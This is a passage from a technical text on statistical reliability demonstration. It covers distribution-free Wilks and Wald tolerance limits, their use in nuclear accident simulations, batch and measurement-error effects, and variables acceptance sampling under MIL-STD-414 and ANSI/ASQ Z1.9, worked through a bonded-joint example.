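Without the assumption of normality, the margin needed for 99% roughly triples, even if the engineer still assumes the distribution has a single peak. Under the most favourable of these bounds, the joints would barely reach 95%, with no margin for sampling error.

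That error matters because the inequalities hold for the true mean and standard deviation. When Blatman and colleagues inserted estimates from samples of ten, the Camp–Meidell bound understated the risk in 16% of cases and the Van Dantzig bound in 22%. They then added a *bootstrap*, in which the computer draws many new samples from the original one, with replacement, recalculates the bound for each and takes a high value. This reduced the figures to 7% and 10%, and to 1% or less with samples of 30. However, a bootstrap can only reuse values already in the sample. If none of the 20 joints was oily, none of the resamples contains an oily joint, and the estimated standard deviation remains too small.

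The 21 waste objects show how conservative these inequalities can be. Only one object exceeded 100 becquerels per square centimetre, but with the bootstrap at 95% confidence, the upper bounds on the share of all objects above that level were 45% for Cantelli, 27% for Camp–Meidell and 23% for Van Dantzig. Counting exceedances gives a slightly lower bound, 21%, with no assumption about shape. At the highest reading, 157, the single-peak bound was 8%, compared with 13% for the distribution-free limit that uses the largest value. The inequalities are therefore most useful for thresholds near or above the largest reading, where there are few or no exceedances to count. If the margin is too small for the inequalities and nobody can justify a distribution shape, the fallback is Wilks's distribution-free limit.

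## Tolerance limits without a distribution: Wilks's method

Wilks's tolerance limit is one of the measured values. An engineer who breaks 59 joints and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution can use the strength of the weakest joint as a 95/95 lower limit. For a quantity that must not be too high, such as a temperature, the highest of 59 values is a 95/95 upper limit.

The proof takes a few lines. Let q be the population's 95% quantile, the value that 95% of units lie below. The largest of n independent measurements lies above q unless all n fall below it. Each falls below q with probability 0.95, so

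confidence = 1 − 0.95^n.

This probability is 94.9% for 58 measurements and 95.2% for 59. The formula is the success-run formula, and it does not depend on the shape of the distribution. For a lower limit, the same argument applies to the smallest value and the 5% quantile.

### The same test as counting passes

Wilks's method matches the success run because the weakest of 59 joints holds 10 N exactly when all 59 do. An engineer who compares Wilks's limit with the specification limit therefore always reaches the same decision as one who counts passes. With 20 joints, the weakest value supports a claim of 86% reliability, just as 20 passes do.

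The engineer can also use the second-weakest joint, or the r-th weakest. That value lies at or below the population's 5% point if at least r of the n joints do. The number of joints that do so follows a binomial distribution, which gives

confidence = 1 − Σ C(n, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(n−j), summed over j from 0 to r − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j joints from n. The r-th weakest joint holds 10 N exactly when fewer than r joints break below 10 N. Each of these limits therefore corresponds to a counting plan that allows r − 1 failures.

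| Value used as the 95/95 limit | Units needed | Failures allowed in the equivalent count | Chance that a 99%-reliable product passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most extreme | 59 | 0 | 55% |
| Second | 93 | 1 | 76% |
| Third | 124 | 2 | 87% |
| Fourth | 153 | 3 | 93% |
| Fifth | 181 | 4 | 96% |

Statisticians usually analyse such counts with a confidence bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For x failures in n units, the upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which the probability of x or fewer failures is 5%. One failure in 93 units gives a bound just under 5%, so the product passes. Mendizábal Sanz (2024), in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, calls the two methods duals. Wilks's method bounds a quantile and compares the bound with the specification limit, while Clopper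 and Pearson's method bounds the share of units beyond that limit and compares the bound with 5%.

An engineer who drops the assumption of normality therefore also loses the reduction in sample size. Wilks's method uses only the ranks of the values. According to *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, Robbins proved that distribution-free limits can come only from order statistics, the sample values identified by their rank.

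Some methods relax this rule. Mendizábal Sanz describes one that interpolates between neighbouring order statistics and another, from Young and Mathew, that extrapolates beyond the most extreme value when the sample is too small. Neither can give an exact guarantee for every distribution. Extrapolation also cannot reveal a separate failure mode, such as the oily joints, that the sample missed.

### How much of the population the limit covers

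The proof gives the probability that the limit covers at least 95% of the population, but the full distribution of the coverage is also known. Replacing each measurement with its percentile in the population gives values that are uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, whatever the shape of the original distribution. The distribution of the coverage therefore doesn't depend on that shape.

The n measurements cut the population into n + 1 slices, and each slice holds 1/(n + 1) of the population on average. The share between the r-th and s-th smallest values follows a *beta distribution*, whose density at x is proportional to

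x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1),

where a = s − r is the number of slices inside the interval and b = n + 1 − a is the number outside. The average coverage is a/(n + 1). For a one-sided limit at the largest of 59 values, 59 of the 60 slices are inside, so the average is 98.3%.

The distribution depends only on how many slices the interval leaves out, not on which ones. The interval from the smallest to the largest value leaves out one slice at each end, and a one-sided limit at the second-largest value leaves out the top two, so both need 93 units for a 95/95 claim. Murphy (1948), in *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits*, used this to draw a single set of graphs that covers all such intervals for samples of up to 500.

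If both specification limits are known in advance, 59 passes are enough, because a unit passes only if it lies between them. An interval whose ends both come from the sample takes 93 units, 34 more. Mendizábal Sanz gives a method that needs only 59 units if the engineer can name a central value before the test. The engineer calculates each unit's distance from that value and takes the largest of the 59 distances as the half-width of the interval. The interval may be wide if the central value is poorly chosen. Controlling each tail separately takes more units, and an equal-tailed 95/95 interval from the sample extremes needs 146.

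*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* points out that Wilks's method is often more conservative than necessary because ranks are whole numbers. An engineer with 92 joints still has to use the weakest joint's strength as the limit, which gives 99.1% confidence instead of the required 95%. With 93 joints, the engineer could use the second-weakest.

### What the measurements still add

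A manufacturer that has to test 59 units either way may prefer to measure their strengths rather than record only whether they pass. If the joints have normally distributed strengths with a mean of 14.0 N and a standard deviation of 1.5 N, the weakest of 59 will break at about 10.5 N on average. Reporting this value supports a 95/95 claim for any requirement up to 10.5 N, whereas reporting 59 passes at 10 N supports the claim only for 10 N. The measured value also shows how close the weakest joint came to failing the 10 N requirement.

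The specification limit can be set after the test. A designer can measure the joints now and choose the required strength next year. With pass/fail data, a new requirement would need a new test unless it were lower than the one already tested. The requirement can validly be set just below the weakest result, because the theorem's guarantee applies to the weakest value itself.

With measurements, the engineer can also calculate a normal-theory limit from the same joints. The plan should specify in advance which of the two limits determines the result.

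### Computer runs of a nuclear accident

Some of the heaviest use of Wilks's method has been in nuclear safety, where each "unit" is one run of a computer program that simulates an accident. In a typical simulation, a pipe breaks and the reactor loses cooling water. The analyst must show that the metal cladding around the fuel stays below a temperature limit.

US regulators originally required deliberately pessimistic calculations. In the late 1980s they began to accept "best-estimate" calculations accompanied by an uncertainty analysis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term to mean realistic, not in its statistical sense. According to Mendizábal Sanz, the revised rule required a plant to meet the limits with a "high level of probability", which an accompanying guide set at 95%. Neither document set a confidence level to account for the limited number of runs.

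The earliest best-estimate method fitted a simple formula to the program's results, using the seven inputs that most affected the peak temperature, and then sampled the formula. Around 1990 the German safety organisation GRS began sampling the program itself and applying Wilks's formula. For each run, the analyst draws every uncertain input at random from its assumed distribution. The output is then a random draw from the output distribution, so 59 runs are enough whether there are seven uncertain inputs or 70. Most analysts adopted this approach, and regulators began to require an explicit confidence level, usually 95/95.

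Mui and Kozlowski (2017), in *Confirmation of Wilks’ Method with TRACE Modeling of BWR Spray Cooling*, tried the method on a simulation of a Swedish experiment in which sprayed water cooled an electrically heated copy of a fuel assembly. They varied 31 inputs and ran the program 1,000 times with uniform input distributions and 1,000 times with normal ones. From each set of results, they made 1,000 draws of 59 and recorded the highest temperature in each draw. This temperature exceeded the set's 95% point in 949 draws for the uniform inputs and 948 for the normal ones. The formula predicts about 952, and a difference of seven in either direction would be ordinary chance variation.

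That agreement is reassuring about the sampling, although the theorem needs no experimental confirmation. A more important limitation is that Wilks's limit describes the program's output under the assumed inputs, so more runs cannot correct an error in the program. In the same data, the simulated peak temperature averaged about 960 °C, compared with 887 °C in the real experiment. This overestimate was conservative, but the 59 runs would not have revealed a 70 °C underestimate either.

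### The price in overshoot and coverage

A limit that must exceed the 95% point in 95% of samples will usually exceed it by some distance. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, measured this distance for normally distributed output. The highest of 59 runs is on average 2.313 standard deviations above the mean, while the true 95% point is at 1.645, so the limit is 41% too far out. The fourth-highest of 153 runs averages 1.989, which is 21% too far out. (Their table describes 2.313 as the 99.97th percentile, but on a normal curve it is the 98.96th. The other percentiles in the table are correct to within about 0.01, so this one looks like a misprint.)

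The 41% overshoot is a percentage of the distance from the mean to the 95% point, not of the temperature itself. In Mui and Kozlowski's simulations the standard deviation was 55 to 59 °C, so the overshoot would be a little under 40 °C on a 95% point of about 1,060 °C. This matters only if the design is within about 40 °C of its limit.

Mendizábal Sanz compares Wilks's limits with normal-theory limits by their average coverage. The table combines these figures with Hallee and Metzroth's. All are for a 95/95 limit, and the overshoot and the last column assume normal data.

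| Runs | Value used by Wilks's method | Average overshoot | Average coverage, Wilks | Average coverage, normal theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest | 41% | 98.3% | 97.5% |
| 93 | Second-highest | 29% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| 124 | Third-highest | 24% | 97.6% | 96.9% |
| 153 | Fourth-highest | 21% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| 181 | Fifth-highest | 19% | 97.3% | 96.6% |

The differences in coverage look small, but closing them takes many runs. Wilks's method needs between 124 and 153 runs to match the 97.5% that normal theory reaches with 59. In the other direction, Mendizábal Sanz gives 98.4% for a normal-theory limit from 20 runs, about the same as Wilks's limit from 59. (Mendizábal Sanz's k-factors are slightly too small, with 2.378 instead of 2.396 for 20 units, but this changes the coverage by less than 0.1 percentage points.)

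Mendizábal Sanz suggests that a regulator may see Wilks's caution as an advantage, because it tends to push results closer to the acceptance limit. This argument is weak for normally distributed output. A design that is exactly 95% reliable has about a 5% chance of passing under either method, so the main effect of the extra caution is that good designs fail more often. The benefit of Wilks's method is that the 5% still holds when the output is not normal.

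Researchers disagree about whether to use more than 59 runs. Hallee and Metzroth recommended 153 for a program used at Idaho National Laboratory, where an older method had taken about 1,200 runs to get within about 3% of the true value. Mui and Kozlowski argue that higher ranks bring no benefit in licensing, since the most extreme value is enough to show that a design is safe. That is true of a design that passes, but a good design is much more likely to pass with 153 runs than with 59, so the extra runs are worth doing when the margin is thin and each run takes little computation. Porter's *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation, and discusses when an analyst might need a higher rank.

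### The objection from repeated maxima

Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, argue that the 95/95 method has a "remarkable weakness". They simulated 58 runs of a program with log-normal output (58 runs give just under 95% confidence) and found a maximum of about 45. They then repeated the whole exercise 1,000 times. In 224 of the repetitions the maximum was higher than 45. They also proved a general result: if an analyst repeats the sampling n times, the probability that at least k of the new maxima exceed the original one is

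1 − k/(n + 1).

For a single repetition this is one half. Pál and Makai conclude that the method needs a larger safety margin.

The mathematics is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If two samples are the same size, the second has the higher maximum half the time, because either order is equally likely. The same is true of two sample means or two normal-theory limits, and no estimate from a random sample could avoid it. Wilks's guarantee concerns how often the maximum exceeds the 95% point of the population, which was 27.7 in this simulation. By Pál and Makai's own count, 949 of the 1,000 maxima exceeded it, almost exactly the number the formula predicts.

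The objection does correct the common misreading that the highest of 59 runs is a worst case. Up to 5% of future runs may exceed that value even when the claim is true. The maxima in the simulation ranged from 22.6 to 132.3, so two analysts who follow the same valid procedure can report very different limits. A higher rank reduces this scatter, as Blatman and colleagues note, but requires more runs.

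*Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) extends the objection with an imaginary device that has 2,500 possible states, about one in 100 of which clearly exceeds the safety limit. A sample of 59 states misses all of these about 55% of the time, and the device passes. The 95/95 claim is still true, because the device is about 99% reliable. Anyone who finds a 1% failure rate unacceptable should require a reliability higher than 95%. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence would take 2,995 runs with no failures.

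Pál and Makai propose the *sign test* as an alternative. The analyst counts how many runs stay below the safety limit and calculates a lower confidence bound for the probability of staying below it. This is the counting test again, and with exact calculations it gives the same decision as Wilks's method for the same runs, so it doesn't fix any of that method's weaknesses. It is convenient for runs with several outputs, because a run counts as a success only if every output meets its limit.

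Their table of acceptable results is also slightly too lenient because it uses a normal approximation to the binomial distribution. It accepts two failures in 110 runs, but the exact calculation requires 124 runs. With 110 runs, a design that is exactly 95% reliable would pass 8.3% of the time.

### Redrawing the sample and stopping early

The guarantee applies to one sample of a size fixed in advance, so it no longer holds if an analyst draws another 59 runs because the highest of the first 59 was above the safety limit. A 95%-reliable design has a 4.8% chance of passing one 59-run test, but a 9.5% chance of passing at least one of two and a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten. An analyst who keeps going until 59 runs in a row succeed will eventually pass almost any design. A 95%-reliable design would pass after about 390 runs on average.

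Moving to a higher rank after a failure is a subtler version of the same mistake. Suppose one of the first 59 runs exceeds the limit, so the analyst adds 34 runs and uses the second-highest of the 93. If that value also exceeds the limit, the analyst adds 31 more and uses the third-highest of the 124. Each test is valid alone, but the cumulative risk rises from 4.8% to 7.5% after the second test and 9.3% after the third.

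If the plan allows no failures, the analyst can stop at the first failure without weakening the guarantee, because the remaining runs could not change the result. But stopping after 40 successes because the results look good gives only 87% confidence in 95% reliability.

Redrawing is a particular danger with simulations because a second sample takes only computing time and leaves no broken specimens. Computers generate their "random" inputs from a starting number called a seed, and a new seed produces a new sample. Mendizábal Sanz therefore advises regulators to set the seed themselves or verify that it comes from an automatic process the analyst does not control.

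## Several batches, noisy instruments and several characteristics

The limits described so far assume that the measurements are independent draws from one population, that the instrument reads correctly, and that one property decides whether a unit passes. Many tests violate at least one of these assumptions.

### Variation between batches

Suppose the adhesive for the bonded joints comes in batches, and some batches bond better than others. Statisticians describe this with a *one-way random-effects model*:

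X_ij = μ + b_i + e_ij.

Here X_ij is the strength of the j-th joint from batch i, and μ is the mean over all batches. The batch effect b_i is normal with mean zero and variance σ_b², and the joint's deviation from its batch mean, e_ij, is normal with mean zero and variance σ_w². A claim about future production covers joints from batches not yet made, so the relevant variance is the total, σ_b² + σ_w².

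Twenty joints from one batch share the same b_i, so their standard deviation estimates only σ_w, and testing more joints from that batch would not help estimate σ_b. A success run can also miss variation between batches. If one batch in ten were bad throughout, 59 joints from a single batch would all pass 90% of the time, and 59 joints spread over five batches would still all pass 59% of the time.

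Suppose the 20 joints came from five batches of four, with batch means of 12.2, 13.1, 14.1, 14.9 and 15.7 N. The overall mean is still 14.0 N and the overall standard deviation is still 1.5 N, so the ordinary calculation gives 10.4 N and the joints pass. But most of the variation is between batches. The standard deviation of the batch means is 1.39 N, while the standard deviation within a batch is 0.88 N.

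Krishnamoorthy and Mathew (2004), in *One-Sided Tolerance Limits in Balanced and Unbalanced One-Way Random Models*, give an approximate limit that allows for this. For B batches of m joints each, it is

x̄ − t(B − 1; C; δ) × s_B/√B, with δ = z_R × √(B + (B − 1) × F × SS_w/SS_b),

where

- s_B is the standard deviation of the batch means
- SS_w is the sum of squared deviations of the joints from their batch means (11.7 here)
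- SS_b is m times the sum of squared deviations of the batch means from x̄ (31.0 here)
- F is the 1 − C quantile of the F distribution, which describes the ratio of two variance estimates, with B − 1 and B(m − 1) degrees of freedom (0.171 here).

This makes δ 3.77, and the noncentral t quantile with four degrees of freedom is about 9.6. The limit is

14.0 − 9.6 × 1.39/√5 = 8.0 N,

so the same 20 measurements now fail the 10 N requirement. The multiplier on s_B is 4.3, close to the 4.2 that applies to a sample of five. With batches this different, 20 joints from five batches are worth little more than five measurements.

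If the true variances matched these estimates, the ordinary limit would have only about 79% confidence, and a product with exactly 95% reliability would pass about one time in five. Testing a single batch would be worse. Twenty joints from the strongest batch would typically give a limit of 13.6 N, although about 40% of all joints would be weaker than that.

The effect is also large in real data. Krishnamoorthy and Mathew analyse the tensile strength of a composite material for aircraft, with five specimens from each of five batches and a mean of 388.4. Their 90/95 lower limit (a "B-basis value" in NIST's terms for composites) is 338.2, while treating the 25 specimens as one random sample gives about 359.9. If the required strength were 350, the material would pass only if the differences between batches were ignored. *Design Allowables from Regression Models Using Data from Several Batches*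 (1996) describes combining all the batches as the usual approach at the time.

The best remedy is to sample more batches. In one set of Krishnamoorthy and Mathew's simulations, half the variance lay between batches, and an upper 90/95 limit had to exceed a point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The limit averaged 2.07 standard deviations above the mean with two specimens from each of ten batches, and 3.99 with a thousand specimens from each of three. The 20 specimens gave a much tighter limit than the 3,000 because they came from more batches. One joint from each of 20 randomly chosen batches would be an ordinary random sample, so the usual k-factor would apply.

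The approximate formula works well when at least half the variance is between batches. When batches barely differ, it can be too lenient. In simulations with 15 batches of ten and no batch effect, its confidence fell to 76%. For such cases, Krishnamoorthy and Mathew offer a slower method that simulates the random parts of the calculation thousands of times and takes the required percentile of the results. Its confidence stayed close to 95% or above.

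The "batches" can also be people. In *Upper Limits for Exceedance Probabilities Under the One-Way Random Effects Model*, Krishnamoorthy, Mathew and Ramachandran apply the model to workers whose exposure to a contaminant is measured over several shifts. They point out that an established method, which treats all the measurements as one random sample, is valid only if exposure does not vary between workers.

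### Limits for the batches already tested

ISO 16269-6 has a procedure for several normal samples with a common standard deviation. It gives a separate limit for each batch tested and none for future batches, unlike the random-effects method, with which it is easily confused.

Young describes a method of this kind. The engineer combines the variation within all the batches into one standard deviation, s_w, and calculates each batch's limit as its own mean minus k × s_w. The k-factor uses the degrees of freedom of s_w, which gives

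k = t(B(m − 1); C; √m·z_R)/√m.

For the joints, k is 2.86, compared with 5.14 for a batch of four on its own, because the pooled estimate of the spread has 15 degrees of freedom instead of three and is much more precise. The 95/95 limits run from 9.7 N for the weakest batch to 13.2 N for the strongest. A manufacturer could release four of these five batches, with 95% confidence in each one separately, but the calculation doesn't cover any other batches.

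### Measurement error

A force gauge adds its own random error to each reading. If the error is independent of the true strength and averages zero, the variances add:

σ_observed² = σ_true² + σ_error².

The extra spread reduces the lower tolerance limit. The table shows this for a typical sample of 20 joints with a mean of 14.0 N and a true standard deviation of 1.5 N.

| Standard deviation of the gauge error, N | Observed standard deviation, N | 95/95 limit, N |
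|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 10.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.53 | 10.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 10.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.80 | 9.7 |

This error is on the safe side. If the measurement errors are normal, more than 95% of the true strengths exceed a limit that 95% of the readings exceed. But a poor gauge can make the manufacturer's good joints fail the test. Because the variances add, a gauge error up to about a fifth of the product's spread has little effect.

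A bias, by contrast, can make the limit too high or too low. If the gauge reads 0.5 N too high, the limit of 10.4 N should be 9.9 N, and the joints pass when they should fail. The bias leaves s unchanged, so the data do not reveal it, and testing more joints does not reduce it. Calibration drift can have the same effect. If the gauge's zero point shifts from day to day and the engineer pulls all 20 joints in one morning, every reading contains the same error. Poor resolution can also make the limit too high by hiding variation altogether.

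Subtracting the variance of a known gauge error from the observed variance adds uncertainty that the ordinary k-factor does not allow for. With a gauge error of 1.0 N, the subtraction would recover the true standard deviation of 1.5 N and raise the limit from 9.7 back to 10.4 N, but that limit would not account for the added uncertainty. Krishnamoorthy and Mathew derive limits that do, for data with repeated readings of each unit. Their formula resembles the one for batches, with units in place of batches and readings in place of joints.

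In one example, a laboratory measured the sulfur content of four bottles of coal twice each, and the average was 4.644. The bottles differed no more than the error between readings would explain, so the best estimate of the true variation between bottles is zero. The 99/95 upper limit for the true content is still 4.91 to 4.92, depending on the method, because four bottles are too few to rule out real differences. By the same approximation, the limit for single readings would be about 4.96, so removing the measurement error lowers the limit only slightly here.

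This approach does not suit destructive tests, because an engineer cannot break the same joint twice. The engineer can estimate the gauge error from known weights, but using a better gauge is usually simpler than correcting for the error.

### Several requirements at once

Suppose each joint must hold 10 N, must not leak and must have a low electrical resistance, and the manufacturer has a separate 95/95 claim for each requirement. If different joints fail each requirement, as many as 15% could fail at least one. Each claim also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. The three claims together therefore support only 85% reliability with 85% confidence.

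A *Bonferroni split* fixes this by dividing both allowances among the requirements. For D requirements, each one needs

reliability 1 − (1 − R)/D and confidence 1 − (1 − C)/D.

For three requirements at 95/95, the coverage and confidence for each requirement both become 98.33%. Then at most 5% of joints fail any requirement, and the chance that any of the three limits is wrong is at most 5%, however the properties are related. For 20 measured joints, the one-sided k-factor rises from 2.40 to about 3.38, which would lower the strength limit from 10.4 to 8.9 N. For distribution-free limits, Mendizábal Sanz gives sample sizes of 146 units for two requirements, 244 for three and 1,058 for ten. If the three properties are independent and each is tested on its own units, the sample size falls only from 244 to 239.

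Pass/fail counting avoids the split. The engineer records a joint as a success only if it meets all three requirements, and 59 successes in a row support a 95/95 claim for all three together. This works for any number of requirements, however they are related, but it gives up the smaller sample that measurement can allow. For a product with several requirements, measuring 20 units is a realistic substitute for counting 59 only if the margins are generous on all of them.

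*Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* shows how counting failures separately for each output can overstate joint reliability. In 100 simulated runs with two weakly correlated outputs, each output exceeded its limit twice, which supports 93.8% reliability for each at 95% confidence. But the failures occurred in four different runs, so the data support a joint reliability of only 91.1%. The paper advises testing first whether the outputs are dependent, and treating them separately only if they are not. Even then, the separate figures must be combined, because two independent outputs that each comply 95% of the time both comply only about 90% of the time.

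### Wald's extension of Wilks's method

In 1943 Abraham Wald extended Wilks's limits to several properties measured on the same units. For upper limits on three outputs of a computer simulation, the analyst:

1. takes the highest value of the first output as its limit, and sets that run aside
2. takes the highest value of the second output among the remaining runs, and sets that run aside too
3. takes the highest value of the third output among the runs still left.

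The three limits form a box. Each step cuts off one slice of the population, as in the one-output case, so the box for D outputs has the same coverage distribution as a single-output limit at the D-th highest value. A joint 95/95 claim takes 59 runs for one output, 93 for two and 124 for three. If every output needs both a lower and an upper limit, two outputs take 153 runs and three take 207.

The analyst has to fix the order of the outputs beforehand, because a different order can set different runs aside and produce different limits.

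### Do three accident outputs need 59 runs?

In the simulated loss of reactor coolant, the regulator limits the peak temperature of the cladding, how much of it oxidises, and how much hydrogen the reaction produces. In a long-running dispute, one side holds that 59 runs are enough for all three outputs, as they are for temperature alone, while Pál and Makai hold that dependent outputs require Wald's larger numbers of runs.

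Both numbers are correct, but for different claims. If all 59 runs stay below all three regulatory limits, they form a success run and support a joint 95/95 claim about those limits.

If the analyst instead reports the highest temperature, oxidation and hydrogen from those runs, each maximum is a valid 95/95 limit for its own output. But the guaranteed confidence that 95% of possible runs lie below all three maxima is only 57%, because different possible runs can exceed each maximum. Raising it to 95% for any relationship between the outputs takes 124 runs.

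| Runs | What the analyst does | What the number assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Counts the runs that meet all three limits and finds no failures | The limits were set before the runs, and each run produces all three outputs |
| 59 | Reduces the three outputs to one number and applies Wilks's method | A reference value for each output, chosen before the runs |
| 124 | Builds Wald's box | Each run produces all three outputs, and the analyst fixes their order beforehand |
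| 244 | Tests each output separately at 98.33/98.33 | Nothing about how the outputs are related |

The second method, which Mendizábal Sanz describes, divides each output by its reference value and keeps the largest of the three ratios from each run. The largest ratio in 59 runs is a 95/95 limit for all three outputs. If the reference values are the regulatory limits, a result below 1 means that every run met all three, so this gives the same decision as counting. But the output closest to its limit determines the result, which can leave very loose bounds on the other two. The 244-run method is useful when different teams or programs calculate the outputs, so that no single run contains all three.

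For a regulator with fixed limits, the case for 59 runs is stronger. The analyst sets aside only two runs before the last step, so Wald's box fits inside those limits only if at most two of the 124 runs break any of them. Any sample that passes Wald's test would therefore also pass a simple count of 124 runs with two failures allowed. The extra runs are worthwhile if the analyst needs a separate bound for each output, perhaps to compare with limits set later.

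All these numbers are valid only if the runs are drawn independently at random. Mendizábal Sanz warns against combining Wilks's or Wald's method with *Latin hypercube sampling*, which spreads the inputs evenly over their ranges. This popular technique usually gives more precise estimates from the same number of runs, but the runs are not independent, so the formulas that give 59 and 124 do not apply.

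## Acceptance sampling by variables: MIL-STD-414 and ANSI/ASQ Z1.9

A manufacturer usually verifies a design once, but its customers must decide whether to accept or return each lot they receive. *Acceptance sampling* is a set of rules for that decision. In a variables plan, an inspector measures a small random sample from the lot, calculates (x̄ − L)/s, and accepts the lot if the result is at least a published constant k.

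A tolerance-limit test uses the same statistic, since its criterion, x̄ − k·s ≥ L, is the same inequality rearranged. But the published k usually comes from a different requirement and is too small for a 95/95 claim. A reviewer who reads "accepted to Z1.9, AQL 1%" in a verification report therefore cannot assume the product meets a 95/95 requirement.

### From Lieberman and Resnikoff to the current standards

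Lieberman and Resnikoff published the theory behind acceptance sampling by variables in 1955. According to the online textbook chapter *Variables Sampling Plans*, the US Department of Defense based its 1957 standard, MIL-STD-414, on their work. The standard offered buyers a smaller-sample alternative to MIL-STD-105, the military standard for pass/fail inspection.

MIL-STD-414 and MIL-STD-105 originally gave nearly the same protection, but later revisions of MIL-STD-105 ended that equivalence. Commander Gascoigne of the British Navy showed how to restore it, and the civilian standard Z1.9 adopted his solution in 1980. In *Revision to Military Standard 414*, Cook (1983) urged the Department of Defense to make similar changes. Cook also complained that the standard gave inspectors six procedures and no advice on which to prefer. The department instead cancelled MIL-STD-414 on 2 February 1999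 and referred users to Z1.9 in *MIL-STD-414 (Notice 2)* (1999), which is publicly available on EverySpec.

ASQ lists the 2003 editions of Z1.9 and its pass/fail counterpart, Z1.4, both reaffirmed in 2018. The international equivalent of Z1.9 is ISO 3951-1, whose latest edition is *Sampling procedures for inspection by variables* (2022).

Old drawings that cite MIL-STD-414 need care because its tables use different labels from those in Z1.9. For a lot of 1,000 units at the normal inspection level, MIL-STD-414 gives code letter K, while Z1.9 gives J.

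### One plan from lot size to decision

Suppose a supplier delivers bonded joints in lots of 1,000, and each joint must hold 11 N. The buyer and supplier first agree on an *acceptance quality limit* (AQL), the highest average percentage of nonconforming units that the buyer will tolerate over a continuing series of lots. (Before 2003, AQL stood for "acceptable quality level".) Here the AQL is 1%. The inspector then:

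1. looks up the lot size at inspection level II, the default, which gives code letter J for lots of 501 to 1,200
2. reads the sample size for letter J, which is 35 if the standard deviation is unknown
3. reads the constant for letter J and an AQL of 1%, which is k = 1.89
4. measures 35 randomly chosen joints and calculates (x̄ − L)/s.

If the joints have a mean of 14.0 N and a standard deviation of 1.5 N, the result is (14.0 − 11)/1.5 = 2.00. This is above 1.89, so the inspector accepts the lot. This procedure is Form 1 in the standard and the k-method in textbooks.

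Form 2, or the M-method, reaches the same decision by estimating the percentage of the lot that is nonconforming. Write Q for (x̄ − L)/s. The estimate is the area to the left of

x = ½ − ½ × Q × √n/(n − 1)

under a symmetric beta distribution with both parameters equal to n/2 − 1. If x is negative, the estimate is zero. Lieberman and Resnikoff chose this estimate because it is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals the true percentage, and it varies less from sample to sample than any other unbiased estimate. The maximum allowable percentage, M, comes from the same formula with k in place of Q.

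For the joints, x is 0.326 and the estimate is 2.0%. This is below M, which is about 2.7%, so the inspector again accepts the lot. With a single specification limit, the two forms always agree because a larger Q gives a smaller estimate. With two limits, the inspector adds the estimates for both limits and compares the total with M.

Cook wanted to abolish Form 1 because k means little to anyone without statistical training, while a percentage is easy to understand. But the percentage is also easy to misread, because the 2.0% is only a best estimate. The same 35 measurements give a 95% upper confidence bound of 6.6%.

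### The matched attribute plan

For the same lot size, inspection level and AQL, Z1.4 requires the inspector to test 80 joints and accept the lot if no more than two fail. The table shows how closely the two plans match. The first three rows use figures Cook reprints from the standards, and the last row is calculated from the plans.

| Chance that the lot is accepted | Nonconforming units, 35 measured | Nonconforming units, 80 counted |
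|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.94% | 1.03% |
| 50% | 3.05% | 3.33% |
| 10% | 6.50% | 6.52% |
| 5% | 7.9% | 7.7% |

Measuring therefore requires 45 fewer joints per lot at almost the same risks. If years of data have established the standard deviation, the measured sample falls to 12. *Variables Sampling Plans* gives a similar comparison for a custom plan that accepts lots with 1% nonconforming 95% of the time and lots with 4.6% nonconforming 10% of the time. The plan requires 172 units for pass/fail inspection, 63 for measurement, or 21 for measurement with a known standard deviation.

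The saving is larger for big lots. For code letter P, which applies to lots of more than 150,000, the inspector measures 200 units instead of classifying 800 as pass or fail. The saving can be modest for small lots. For a lot of 40 with an AQL of 1%, which has code letter D, Cook compares five measured units with eight pass/fail units. On these figures, measuring is worthwhile if it costs no more than 1.6 times as much per unit. But the attribute standard has no eight-unit plan for that AQL, so the inspector must use the next letter's plan, which requires 13 units and raises the limit to 2.6 times.

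### What acceptance demonstrates

In an AQL plan, k is chosen to limit the supplier's risk, so that lots at the AQL usually pass. The 35-unit plan accepts a lot with 1% nonconforming about 94% of the time. It also accepts a lot with 5% nonconforming about 21% of the time, whereas a 95/95 test, which limits the buyer's risk, must accept such product at most 5% of the time.

The reliability that acceptance demonstrates depends on the point on the operating characteristic curve where a lot has only a 5% chance of being accepted. Solving the k-factor formula for R, with n = 35, k = 1.89 and 95% confidence, gives a normal quantile of 1.41. About 7.9% of a normal population lies beyond that point, so acceptance demonstrates a reliability of about 92.1%.

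A lot with 7.9% nonconforming therefore has a 5% chance of acceptance, and worse lots have a smaller chance, so passing this "1%" plan demonstrates 92.1% reliability with 95% confidence. Passing the counted plan demonstrates about 92.3%.

Because Q was 2.00, above the 1.89 needed for acceptance, the 35 measurements support a higher reliability than acceptance alone would: 93.4% with 95% confidence. The joints pass the AQL plan but still fail the 95/95 test, because the tolerance k-factor for 35 units is 2.17, which puts the limit at 10.7 N, below the required 11 N.

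The AQL alone is a poor guide to the reliability a plan demonstrates, because the sample size depends on the lot size. The next table uses Cook's figures for an AQL of 1% at inspection level II. The standards tabulate the 10% point of the operating characteristic, so the reliabilities have 90% confidence instead of 95%.

| Lot size | Code letter | Units measured | Nonconforming units in a lot with a 10% chance of acceptance | Reliability demonstrated with 90% confidence |
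|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26–50 | D | 5 | 28.4% | 71.6% |
| 501–1,200 | J | 35 | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| 3,201–10,000 | L | 75 | 4.3% | 95.7% |
| 150,001–500,000 | P | 200 | 3.0% | 97.0% |

All four plans have an AQL of 1%, but an accepted lot of 40 could easily contain ten nonconforming units.

### Switching rules

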